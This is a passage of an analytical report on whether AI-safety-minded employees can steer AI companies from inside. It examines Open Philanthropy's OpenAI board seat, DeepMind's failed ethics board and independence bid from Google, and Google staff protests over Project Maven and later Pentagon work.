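# Can safety-minded employees steer AI labs from inside? The record at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google

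## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The inside-influence theory is the claim that people who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence can reduce them by working at the companies that build it. Its best-known supporters belong to the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and career advisers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Employees with more immediate concerns, such as biased systems or military contracts, have often acted on the same belief without naming it. This report uses "safety staff" for both groups, meaning everyone at a company whose job or main motive is to prevent harm from AI, whether they run experiments, write policy or review products.

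Safety staff might influence deployment decisions, research culture and norms. Deployment decisions are choices about whether, when and in what form a company releases a system. Research culture is the shared sense within a company of which problems deserve good people and computing time. Norms are habits that spread from one company to the rest of the field, such as publishing an account of a model's hazards on the day of its release. Influence on a deployment decision is easier to trace, because the decision has a date and often written records. Norms build up over years from many causes, so an employee who helped to start one may never be able to prove it.

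Three employers dominate the record before 2023. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, after the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. By 2016 DeepMind employed researchers who worked full time on safety. Google also had its own AI groups, including Google Brain, which began in 2011. Two Brain researchers, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which framed the risk of accidents as problems machine-learning researchers could work on. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023. OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. Amodei moved to OpenAI in 2016 to lead work on safety. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company beneath the non-profit to raise money from investors, chiefly Microsoft. In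 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, which the non-profit still formally controls.

### Where influence comes from

How much employees can change a company depends on their leverage, meaning what the company would lose by refusing them. Advice gives them the least leverage. A researcher who writes a memo or raises a worry in a meeting may persuade people, and sometimes that is enough, but a manager can ignore the advice without consequence.

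An employee has more influence when the company needs her work. If she has fixed a training problem or written the tool that the product team uses every day, colleagues are more likely to listen when she tells them a model is not ready. But she gained this influence by being useful to the company's plans, and she loses some of it each time she opposes them.

A release review, an internal check that a system must pass before deployment, gives safety staff a formal place in the decision. Managers have to hear from them at a fixed point, whatever anyone thinks of their past work. How much influence this gives them depends largely on who sets the timetable and what happens after a bad result, because a review that has three days to run and no power to delay the launch is only advisory.

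Safety staff with a veto can stop a release. But whoever grants the veto can usually withdraw it, replace its holder or reorganise the committee. Legal independence would make that harder, which helps explain why DeepMind's leaders sought it from Google after the sale.

The threat to leave ranks highest because no manager can take it away. It works only if the company needs these particular people, they have somewhere else to go, and enough of them are willing to leave at the same time. Several hundred engineers who are ready to quit endanger the business, but the company can replace a single safety researcher. This is a problem for the theory because the employees with the most leverage are often those who build the most valuable systems. An employee who worries that this work is moving too fast therefore has a reason to do it anyway, since it would give him power inside the lab.

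### The case for going in

Supporters of the theory usually begin by arguing that if a worried applicant turns down an offer, the company will hire the next person on its list, who probably cares less about safety. They also argue that insiders can reach decision-makers more easily. A researcher outside the labs must hope that people inside read her paper, believe it and change what they are doing, while a researcher inside has a manager whose job includes passing her findings to those who decide. Supporters also expect engineers who eat lunch every day with somebody who fears a catastrophe to take the fear more seriously than engineers who only talk to each other. And if a company does become reckless, its employees can keep records and alert the public, which outsiders cannot do.

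A delayed launch or an extra test would count as steering a lab, even if the employee never won an argument with the chief executive. People who think the stakes are enormous will accept poor odds of achieving even a change that small.

Open Philanthropy, a funder, gave an early written statement of this reasoning in *OpenAI General Support* (2017), which explains why it recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. The grant began a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected the money to do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

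Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation that was openly trying to build transformative AI, its term for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, and that was advancing the state of the art with top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted. If transformative AI arrived within twenty years, it reasoned, OpenAI would be fairly likely to have far more influence over the outcome than any group that studied the risks without building the technology. Being close to OpenAI would also help the foundation understand the field and react to situations that nobody could predict in 2017. The foundation was willing to pay a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact".

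Karnofsky's plans for the seat were modest by comparison. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and expected to encourage research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), careful analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. The plan did not mention stopping a release. The money also gave Open Philanthropy little leverage because, as the foundation itself pointed out, OpenAI had other large sources of funds. OpenAI listed four directors a little over two years after its founding, so Karnofsky had one vote in four.

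People at the two organisations also had close personal ties. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. Friends can influence each other, so these ties may have made the partnership more effective. But they also made it harder for each side to judge the other impartially, and the lab could influence the funder as easily as the funder could influence the lab.

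Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) raised a version of that worry in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He reasoned that if the grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else in exchange for the seat. He thought it was the public endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Whether or not he was right about OpenAI's motives, his point applies to employees too. A respected safety researcher who joins a lab lends it some of her reputation immediately, while any influence she gains comes later, if at all.

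Job-seekers encountered the theory through 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives advice on careers with social impact. Its review *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, first published in June 2023, listed the possibility of shaping a lab's approach to governance, security and standards among the advantages of such a job. The organisation revised the review in May 2024 under a new title, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* It left that item out of the advantages in the new summary, and credited "some" roles, rather than the earlier "many", with a high potential for impact. Announcing the revision, Koehler (2024) explained that events of the intervening year had made the organisation more concerned about work at these companies, though it still thought that some people should take such roles. These changes do not measure what insiders achieved, but they suggest that sympathetic advisers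 had grown less sure of the case for influencing labs from inside.

### The case against

Critics of joining the labs reply that an AI company's main output is more capable AI, and that the pressure to produce it distorts the company's other work. They argue that safety researchers can end up working on the product without being ordered to, because projects that help the next launch get computing time and praise, while projects that might produce reasons to stop get neither. After a few years, most of the remaining projects are ones that help launches. The same technique often serves both safety and the product. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Researchers developed it partly to make systems follow human wishes, and it also made chatbots easier to sell.

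Another objection is that safety staff are valuable to a company as proof of good intentions. Their presence reassures idealistic recruits, lawmakers and customers, perhaps even when managers ignore their advice. Critics call this safety-washing. If they are right, a powerless safety team does some harm, because it removes outside pressure the company might otherwise face.

The critics also doubt that steering can work at all. An employee who hopes to change a lab's course has to gain influence in an organisation already committed to speed without adopting its outlook, push against its financial interest, and withstand the reaction until the change takes hold. Each step is possible, but the employee has to manage all of them. Even then, a less scrupulous rival may determine how fast every lab moves.

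The replacement argument, apparently the theory's strongest, depends heavily on the job. Safety teams at leading labs attract many more good applicants than they can hire. If a worried person declines a place on one, another worried person will probably take it, so the gain from accepting may be small. In an ordinary engineering job, the replacement might well care less about safety, but the work itself speeds up AI development. The theory is strongest where someone has a rare skill or unusual authority and would use it differently from the next candidate.

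Much of the remaining disagreement is about how people and companies behave. Defenders accept that a lab changes the outlook of those who join it, but think that the newcomers also change the lab and that the net effect slightly favours caution. Critics expect nearly all the influence to run from the lab to the newcomers. General reasoning cannot settle this, but older work on other institutions gives some idea of what to look for.

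### Voice, exit and the officials who stayed

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by speaking up, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to a complaint when the person making it could leave. But where leaving is easy, the members who care most and argue best tend to go early, and those who stay are less able to reform the organisation. Loyalty, in his sense, is the attachment that keeps such people there long enough for voice to have a chance to work.

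He also described a trap that fits AI unusually well. A customer who switches toothpaste is rid of the old brand, but a member who leaves an organisation that harms the public still lives with the harm. The member can therefore always tell himself that he must stay to prevent something worse, and this reason will seem more convincing as the organisation becomes more dangerous. A researcher who believes that her employer might cause human extinction gains no safety by resigning. Her reason for staying is sincere, and bad news from inside the company won't change it, however bad the news gets.

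Later scholars have argued over how far voice depends on exit. Fifty years after the book appeared, Schoppa argued in *Taking Voice Seriously* that limited chances of exit can themselves push people into collective action. He was objecting to colleagues who had concluded that power comes only from being able to leave easily. AI researchers can leave fairly easily, because rival companies compete to hire them. This makes their threat to leave credible, but a researcher who can be at another lab within a month has less reason to stay and organise her colleagues.

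A closer precedent for the safety researcher is the government official who doubts a war. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, drew on his years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House, from 1961 to 1966, to explain why the doubters there had so little effect on American policy in Vietnam. Part of his explanation was what he called the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most important asset is a reputation for being effective, and he protects it by choosing his fights. He gives way on one question so that people will listen to him on a later one, and when the later question arrives, the same reasoning applies. It also keeps him from resigning in protest, because he would then lose even his small chance of preventing a few bad things.

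Thomson also described how an administration can make dissent comfortable, which he called domestication. Once George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. At intervals during the escalation, they asked him to state his objections. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right. The others felt they had given the case against the war a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Thomson included himself, admitting that he felt a sense of dignity when his senior at the White House called him his "favorite dove". Hirschman, who discussed the essay in his book, added that once everyone knows what the official dissenter will argue, they can discount it in advance.

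Superiors also used the doubters to soothe outside critics, thinking them the best people for the job because they shared the critics' unease. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations, drafting replies to letters and meeting delegations of clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title.

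Thomson's essay calls for some care because it is one man's memoir, written after he had left. He acknowledges that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent. A government at war also differs from a technology company, since Thomson's colleagues could not leave for a competitor. His essay's warning about evidence still applies to AI labs. An observer might find frequent consultation, cordial relations and safety researchers on stage at public events. But a lab that had domesticated its dissenters would look much the same in these respects as one where safety staff had real influence, and the observer could tell them apart only by their decisions.

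### Four questions for every case

To judge whether insiders steered a company, an observer needs answers to four questions.

1. What did the insiders want? The best evidence dates from before the outcome, because afterwards almost any result can pass for a partial success. Safety staff also disagree among themselves, and a decision that pleases one group may be a defeat for another.
2. What did the company do? Announcements and actions often come apart. A company can create a committee that never meets, or promise a review and then shorten it. Actions that cost money, time or market position tell an observer more than statements do.
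3. Would it have done so anyway? This asks for the counterfactual, meaning what the company would have done had the safety staff not been there. Managers may hold back a product because it works badly, costs too much to run or might embarrass them, and then describe the delay as caution.
4. Did the result last? A concession that disappears when a competitor launches something, or when a new executive arrives, bought some time. That may still be worth having, but it is much less than the theory promises.

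The hardest question is what the company would have done without the insiders, and there are only a few ways to approach it. Plans that predate the insiders' objection can show what managers intended. A rival with fewer safety staff offers a rough comparison, although companies differ in many other ways. If the safety staff leave, the company's later behaviour can also give a clue. None of these is an experiment, and a confident answer usually needs two of them to agree.

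The OpenAI grant shows how hard the claim is to test. Open Philanthropy put its aims on record, and listed whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" as a question for its own later review. OpenAI went on to do a good deal of alignment research. But Amodei and Christiano were already there when the grant was made public, and OpenAI's leaders already professed concern about the risks, so much of that research might have happened without Karnofsky. According to a second-hand report, one person said his board seat had led to positive changes, which she could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement. The effect of the money is also disputed. Critics suspect that it sped OpenAI up, while defenders think that without it OpenAI would have gone to investors sooner. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the same year the Amodeis and other former OpenAI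 employees founded Anthropic.

### What outsiders get to see

The problem with the board seat is a general one, in that public evidence overrepresents the failures of safety researchers. When a researcher persuades a manager to drop a dangerous feature, the manager has no reason to announce that it existed. The researcher has usually signed a confidentiality agreement and wants to keep the manager's trust. When she fails, she may be angry enough to talk to a reporter, or she may resign and explain why.

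There is also a bias toward overstating employees' influence. Companies advertise their caution, and employees who stay have their salaries and self-respect as reasons to believe that they make a difference. Nobody can check a private claim of influence. The fact that successes are easier to hide is not enough reason to assume that hidden successes outnumber reported failures.

The lack of public evidence is a fair reason to doubt that safety staff often win large changes, but a poor reason to doubt that they win small ones. If they had persuaded a company to abandon a major product or wait a year, dozens of people would know, and rivals' releases would make the gap visible. An extra test or a slightly later launch could easily leave no public trace.

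The most useful sources are documents written at the time for some other purpose, such as internal messages that later came out in a lawsuit or a leak. Accounts on which managers and dissenters agree are the next most useful. A former employee's story deserves more weight when it includes dates and details that the company could easily contradict, and less when it rests on their impression of what the leadership really cared about.

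## DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for independence from Google

For about seven years after the sale, DeepMind's founders tried to win some legal independence from Google. They wanted people from outside the company to have authority over the lab's most dangerous work. When the talks ended in 2021, the founders got a review board made up mostly of senior Google executives.

*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) gives the fullest account of DeepMind's bid for independence. Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also drew on people with reasons to see things differently, including Suleyman, now estranged from Hassabis, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Few writers have had such access to an AI lab. But his main source was also one of the main negotiators, and neither side has published the documents they argued over.

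### The terms of the sale

Hassabis used to tell employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when large companies began to bid for researchers, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). In 2012 Google bid $44 million to win an auction for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students. DeepMind had also entered the auction but dropped out early.

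Hassabis and his co-founders set two conditions for a buyer. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee its artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human brain can. Google offered $650 million and accepted both conditions. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, and they turned him down.

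Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, supports part of this account in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* He said that Google's bid was not the best financially and that DeepMind chose it partly because of the promised board, though he added that he had not been privy to the negotiations. A LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, titled *Book review*, says that Hassabis chose Google mainly for its computing power and rejected Zuckerberg for failing to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. It also names Suleyman as the founder most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. So the founders gave up money, but only partly for the sake of oversight.

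In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine from The Economist, that the promise was a contract. According to 9to5Google's summary of his report, *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". Hodson's source said that the agreement was far more than a cosmetic concession and gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

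That description comes from one unnamed person. Even if it is accurate, the agreement had a large gap. The board would take control only once AGI existed, and researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. Google could presumably keep using anything short of it. According to rumour, the board included all three founders, which would have made it more a way for DeepMind to keep control than an outside check.

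### One meeting at SpaceX

The board met in a conference room outside Elon Musk's office at SpaceX. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the meeting, date this first meeting to 14 August 2015. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, calls it the "first and only meeting". He lists Google's co-founder Larry Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman (a different Hoffman from the critic of the OpenAI grant) among those present. Musk concluded that the board was worthless. Mallaby also writes that the meeting broke up without reaching any conclusions.

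The choice of members may explain some of this. The founders had asked for technologists and ethicists, but the people Isaacson names were mostly executives and investors. One of the people they invited was Musk, who had a grievance over the sale. He had put $5 million into DeepMind to keep an eye on it, and when he heard that Google planned to buy the company, he tried to raise money for a rival bid. He and a friend also spent an hour on Skype trying to talk Hassabis out of selling to Page.

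In December 2015 Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, announced OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at SpaceX and "then used what they had heard to double-cross him". By his account, the attempt at oversight helped create DeepMind's main rival.

Dated messages suggest that the meeting mattered less than that. The correspondence in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, much of it released in Musk's lawsuit, begins on the night of 25 May 2015, when Altman wrote to Musk that AI was almost certainly coming anyway, so it might be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". On 24 June he proposed a lab that would start with seven to ten people and have a governing group of five, including himself and Musk. Musk replied, "Agree on all". If the August date is right,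 Musk had agreed to the outline of a competing lab about seven weeks before he hosted DeepMind's ethics board.

Isaacson tells the events in a different order, with the SpaceX meeting before Musk's talk with President Obama in May 2015. In his version, Musk looked for other ways to counter Google only after giving up on the council. Isaacson also places a heated argument between Musk and Page about AI at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while Metz and colleagues place it in July 2015. Memories of both events seem to have changed over time. The emails are better evidence because Musk and Altman wrote them at the time, and they show that fear of Google was already driving the plan by May.

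According to AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent free in Elon Musk's head*, Musk gave a related reason in court, testifying that a conversation with Page had inspired him to start OpenAI because Page had shrugged at the idea of AI wiping out humanity. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, recalled that Musk's first question at one dinner was whether Hassabis was evil. Musk would probably have backed a rival lab even if the board had never met, although the meeting may have given him useful information about DeepMind's plans.

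In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis at a press conference whether he would publish anything about the ethics board. Hassabis answered that DeepMind had convened it and that it was "progressing very well". He described it as an internal board that discussed confidential matters, and said its purpose for now was to educate its members. He added that nothing major enough to announce had happened yet, but that DeepMind might say more in future.

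"Progressing very well" was a generous description, though nothing in the answer was strictly false, since the board had met. Its only known meeting had settled nothing, and at least one of its members had just launched a competitor. He may have been thinking of plans to appoint new members. A year later, a DeepMind spokesperson told The Guardian that the company needed independent experts from outside AI and that bringing them up to date would take a long time. DeepMind still refused to name any members or confirm that the board had officially met.

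The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the case for this kind of oversight, defended the silence. He argued that the board was meant for long-term questions, so setting it up well mattered more than setting it up quickly. That was reasonable for someone who assumed the work was under way. Meanwhile, senior people at DeepMind were publicly citing the board as an example of the company's leadership on ethics, so DeepMind was getting credit for a check that nobody outside could inspect.

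### Project Mario

The founders then tried to change DeepMind's legal position, in an effort they called Project Mario. In 2015 Google had reorganised under a new holding company, Alphabet, which owned Google and several smaller businesses with their own chief executives, so separating DeepMind from Google no longer looked strange, at least on paper.

Mallaby describes a plan for a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority, either company would need the support of at least two independents to outvote the other. Alphabet would have kept funding a lab it could no longer direct alone. Much would have depended on who could appoint and remove the independents. In 2016 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, an outline of a deal that usually isn't binding until it becomes a contract.

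Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected that AI was central to Google. This was hard to dispute, since he was reorganising the company's products around AI, and in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go before a huge online audience. The win gave Google more reason to keep DeepMind's founders happy, but it also made the lab much harder to give up.

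Google's change of leadership from Page to Pichai probably hurt DeepMind too, because DeepMind's founders had sold to Google when Page was running it. *Book review* finds signs of considerable tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017 in Mallaby's account, where Pichai sounds short-sighted about AI's potential. The reviewer thinks Google's founders understood the technology's future better but were no longer active enough in the company to make up for Pichai's short-sightedness.

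DeepMind's founders also drew up a $5 billion plan to leave Google. Reid Hoffman, who in Hassabis's view had helped to double-cross him in 2015, pledged $1 billion towards it, more than Google had paid for DeepMind.

Few employees have had as serious an option to leave as DeepMind's founders, but it did not get them what they wanted. Google owned DeepMind and supplied the computers that Hassabis had sold the company to get. DeepMind reported a loss of £477 million for 2019, the year its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. No independent lab had raised money on the necessary scale when the founders were weighing their plan, though OpenAI and Anthropic later did. The two sides had new terms in 2018, but those also collapsed. Suleyman left DeepMind for a job at Google at the end of 2019.

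The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's talks with Google over independence had ended. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) carries an extract with the main claims, all from unnamed people. The founders had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Hassabis told staff on a video call in April that the effort was over. A board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

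The reporter, Parmy Olson, identified this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge on the record that the company had "discussed and explored different structures" within Alphabet over the years, and that it still had "operational autonomy". The accounts of Google calling off the talks and of what Hassabis told his staff still come from anonymous sources, though Mallaby's book reports the same outcome.

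### The panel that did meet

DeepMind did create one outside body that met regularly and published its findings. In 2016 DeepMind was working with British hospitals on Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient showed signs of acute kidney injury. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given it the records of about 1.6 million patients, and many people were uneasy about a Google company holding them. In 2017 the data-protection regulator found that the way the trust shared the records had broken the law.

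DeepMind set up an Independent Review Panel for its health work, and the panel first met in June 2016. According to The Guardian, it planned to meet four times a year and issue an annual statement. Its members included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Donal O'Donoghue, the health service's former lead on kidney care. Suleyman promised that members would have no contract or pay and would be free to discuss their findings publicly. Because the members were publicly known, people would have noticed if they had stopped meeting.

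In its second annual report, in June 2018, the panel also urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet so that the unit's promises to patients and hospitals would last. Five months later, Google announced that it would absorb the Streams team into a new division, Google Health, and the panel closed. The stated reason was that DeepMind had designed the panel for a British unit, and it would not suit a product with global ambitions.

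Google closed the panel while reorganising its health business, because the part of the company the panel was attached to was about to disappear. There is no sign that Google did this to silence the panel, but the closure still shows a weakness of checks built inside a subsidiary. The members' independence protected what they could say but gave them no power over who owned the team they were reviewing, so Google could end the oversight without disagreeing with them.

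### How much the failure proves

The DeepMind case is unusually good evidence because the founders set out what they wanted before the sale and turned down a larger offer. It is also fairly easy to judge what Google would have done without their demands. Facebook refused the same conditions, and nothing suggests that Google would have proposed an independent board itself. Google promised one because the founders demanded it, but seven years later DeepMind had no independent board.

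These founders had far more leverage than ordinary safety staff. They had a rival bidder when they sold, and afterwards they had a world-famous lab, direct access to Google's founders and a billionaire willing to help pay for their departure. They still could not win a formal check on their parent company, so a team of researchers with good arguments is unlikely to win one. Google treated outsiders much the same way in 2019, when it dissolved an AI advisory council little more than a week after announcing it.

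The founders had the most leverage just before they signed, when Google could still lose the company to somebody else. Apparently they settled for a promise to create a board, without fixing who would sit on it or what would happen if it stopped meeting. Hodson's source thought the contract gave DeepMind real legal protection. But founders who already had secure control over AGI would have had less need to spend years asking for a new structure, as they did in Project Mario. This is a reason to suspect that the agreement was weaker than the source believed.

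The founders were responsible for some of the failure. They invited Musk to join the board, and they kept its membership secret, so no outsider could complain when it lapsed. They may also have wanted different things. The reviewer of Mallaby's book thinks that Hassabis was torn between doing great science and steering the arrival of powerful AI, and that he accepted Google's control because he disliked fundraising. A more single-minded group might have got better terms from Google or never sold.

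The case is weaker evidence about everyday influence. The founders asked Google to give up control of what may have been its most valuable research, which is about the most an insider can ask. A company that refuses this might still agree to another month of testing, or drop a feature after a researcher explains how it could go wrong. Managers can grant requests like these without giving up any power, and they can refuse the next one.

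DeepMind also kept some practical freedom for about nine years. It stayed in London, chose most of its own research and spent heavily on scientific problems with no obvious product, such as predicting protein structures. Google may have allowed this partly because the founders kept asking for more freedom, or simply because the results were good for Google's reputation. This freedom ended once Google faced serious competition. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind.

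After the merger it was hard to tell which technology belonged to DeepMind, so it was unclear what a ban on military use of "DeepMind technology" still covered. The question became pressing with Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon. *Why I left Google DeepMind* recounts how a former employee tried to prevent that contract.

### A seat at the table

Mallaby reports that the long negotiation with Google led Hassabis to believe that trust and a say in decisions do more for safety than governance structures. Hassabis came to favor influence from inside after first trying to set up such structures.

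There is a decent case for seeking influence from inside the company rather than through formal structures. The structures failed, while Hassabis went on to lead all of Google's main AI research after the merger. The head of a lab helps to decide what it builds and when a model is ready, long before an outside board would hear of either. A contract written in 2014 about AGI would also have done little to address the chatbots that people began to worry about in 2023, whereas someone inside the company can respond to new problems as they arise.

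But Hassabis has an obvious reason to like this conclusion, because a seat at the table is what he had left when the talks ended. The conclusion also comes close to Thomson's "effectiveness" trap. Hassabis also cannot pass his standing with Pichai on to a successor, and it does not help a researcher several levels below him who has never met Pichai.

Mallaby's judgement of the period suggests that a well-placed individual had less influence than Hassabis's argument requires. He writes that the leading companies were fairly cautious about releases before ChatGPT, but "once ChatGPT had been embraced by consumers, the incentives for gradualism crumbled". *Book review* reads him as leaning towards the view that a race was inevitable, though the reviewer is not convinced. If Mallaby is right, competition was setting the pace, and a trusted insider could do little more than adjust how Google competed.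 Hassabis's own language had changed by five months after the launch of ChatGPT, when he told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and complained that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on Google's lawn.

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes his memo to staff, in which he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand". He wanted time for the big picture, and to "help influence what is to come to the best of my ability". Google was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, and DeepMind had faced a wave of employee protest and lost several leading researchers.

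The new roles may suit him, and an Alphabet-wide title could widen his reach. But he no longer runs the organisation that builds the models, and his argument for personal influence depended heavily on being close to decisions about them. Under the agreement Hodson described, an ethics board would take control of AGI once DeepMind had created it. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the work meant to produce AGI, and he reports to Pichai, who told staff in his own memo that "we have to accelerate all this work".

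## Google employees and military work: Project Maven in 2018, the Pentagon contract in 2026

DeepMind's founders bargained with Google in private, but lower-ranking employees have mostly had to protest publicly, and at Google they have fought hardest over military work. In 2018, about 4,000 of them asked Google to drop a Pentagon contract, and Google let it lapse. In 2026, more than 600 asked it to refuse another, but Google signed within hours. Sundar Pichai ran the company both times and the employees used similar methods, so comparing the two protests can help show what their influence depended on.

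### What Google built for the Pentagon

Project Maven was the US military's first major effort to bring in AI from technology companies. It began in 2017, when the military had about 1,100 drones and analysts had to search their footage for targets. Google's software labelled buildings and other objects in the video to help Air Force analysts find them. Military officials said they would not use weapons that killed without human judgement, but they did not rule out using them in the future. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, warned that work like Google's could help lead to drones that strike on their own.

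Google won the work in September 2017 through another contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that stopped either side from announcing it alone. Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed it in March 2018. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told uneasy staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million.

The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported larger figures from internal emails. Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team wrote that Google would get $15 million over 18 months, and that the budget would reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. She also linked Maven to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently referring to JEDI, a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

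The cost to Google of giving way to its employees was therefore hard to state in one number. Even $250 million a year would have been about a quarter of one per cent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue, an amount Google could easily forgo. But the sales team valued Maven mainly as a way into a much bigger market.

### The 2018 protest

In April 2018 the 4,000 employees told Pichai in a letter that "Google should not be in the business of war". They wanted him to cancel the contract and promise to stay out of "warfare technology" altogether. About a dozen people resigned. By the start of June, more than 700 outside academics had signed a separate letter, and Castelino later put the number above 1,000. Fortune (2018) also reported a petition by workers across the industry, aimed at Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon.

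On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces Gizmodo's account of the meeting, which came from three people. By that account, Greene said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken on the work when it was seeking military business more aggressively.

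Google would probably have kept Maven if nobody had objected. Black's emails predate the protest and show that the sales team expected the work to grow. A month after the story broke, the Pentagon gave Maven another $100 million, so it had not lost interest. Greene blamed the backlash, though she had good reason to present the decision as Google's own idea.

The employees' part in that backlash is harder to separate from that of reporters and academics, but they seem to have moved Google much more by threatening its reputation than by threatening to leave. A dozen resignations could not disrupt a company of about 80,000 people. Executives, however, were already worried about publicity before the protest. In September 2017, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the contract would be "red meat to the media" and urged them to protect Google's positive image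 on AI. The employees then gave reporters a far better story than a subcontract for labelling video, and they kept it going for three months.

### What the employees did not win

Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended. When Greene made her announcement, The Intercept reported that the company had not committed to staying out of other military AI.

Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It also said it would keep working with governments and militaries in other ways. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated a campaign against autonomous weapons, welcomed the pledge. Castelino was less sure that the pledge would hold Google to account or prevent another project like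 Maven. Her doubt was reasonable, because a company could argue that the principal purpose of software for labelling drone footage is to observe people, whatever the military does afterwards.

Google also kept some connection to Maven. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, said another company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers, though not on its AI services. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. Walker wrote that Google was still exploring military work in fields such as cybersecurity, search and rescue, training and health care.

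The protest did affect a much larger contract. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the Principles. It also said that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications, so the Principles may not have been the only reason. Still, Google had hoped Maven would help it win JEDI, and it had given up both within a year.

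This was a substantial victory for employees who did not want to build such systems themselves. It did less for those who did not want the military to have them at all, because other contractors continued the work on Maven.

### The pledge disappears

Google responded to protest very differently by 2024, when it fired dozens of employees after protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Jackson (2025), in *I've Worked at Google for Decades. I'm Sickened by What It's Doing*, puts the number at 50 and says many of them had not taken part directly. Jackson campaigns against the contract, so her account is partisan, but she also describes raising objections through Google's official channels for years before she went public.

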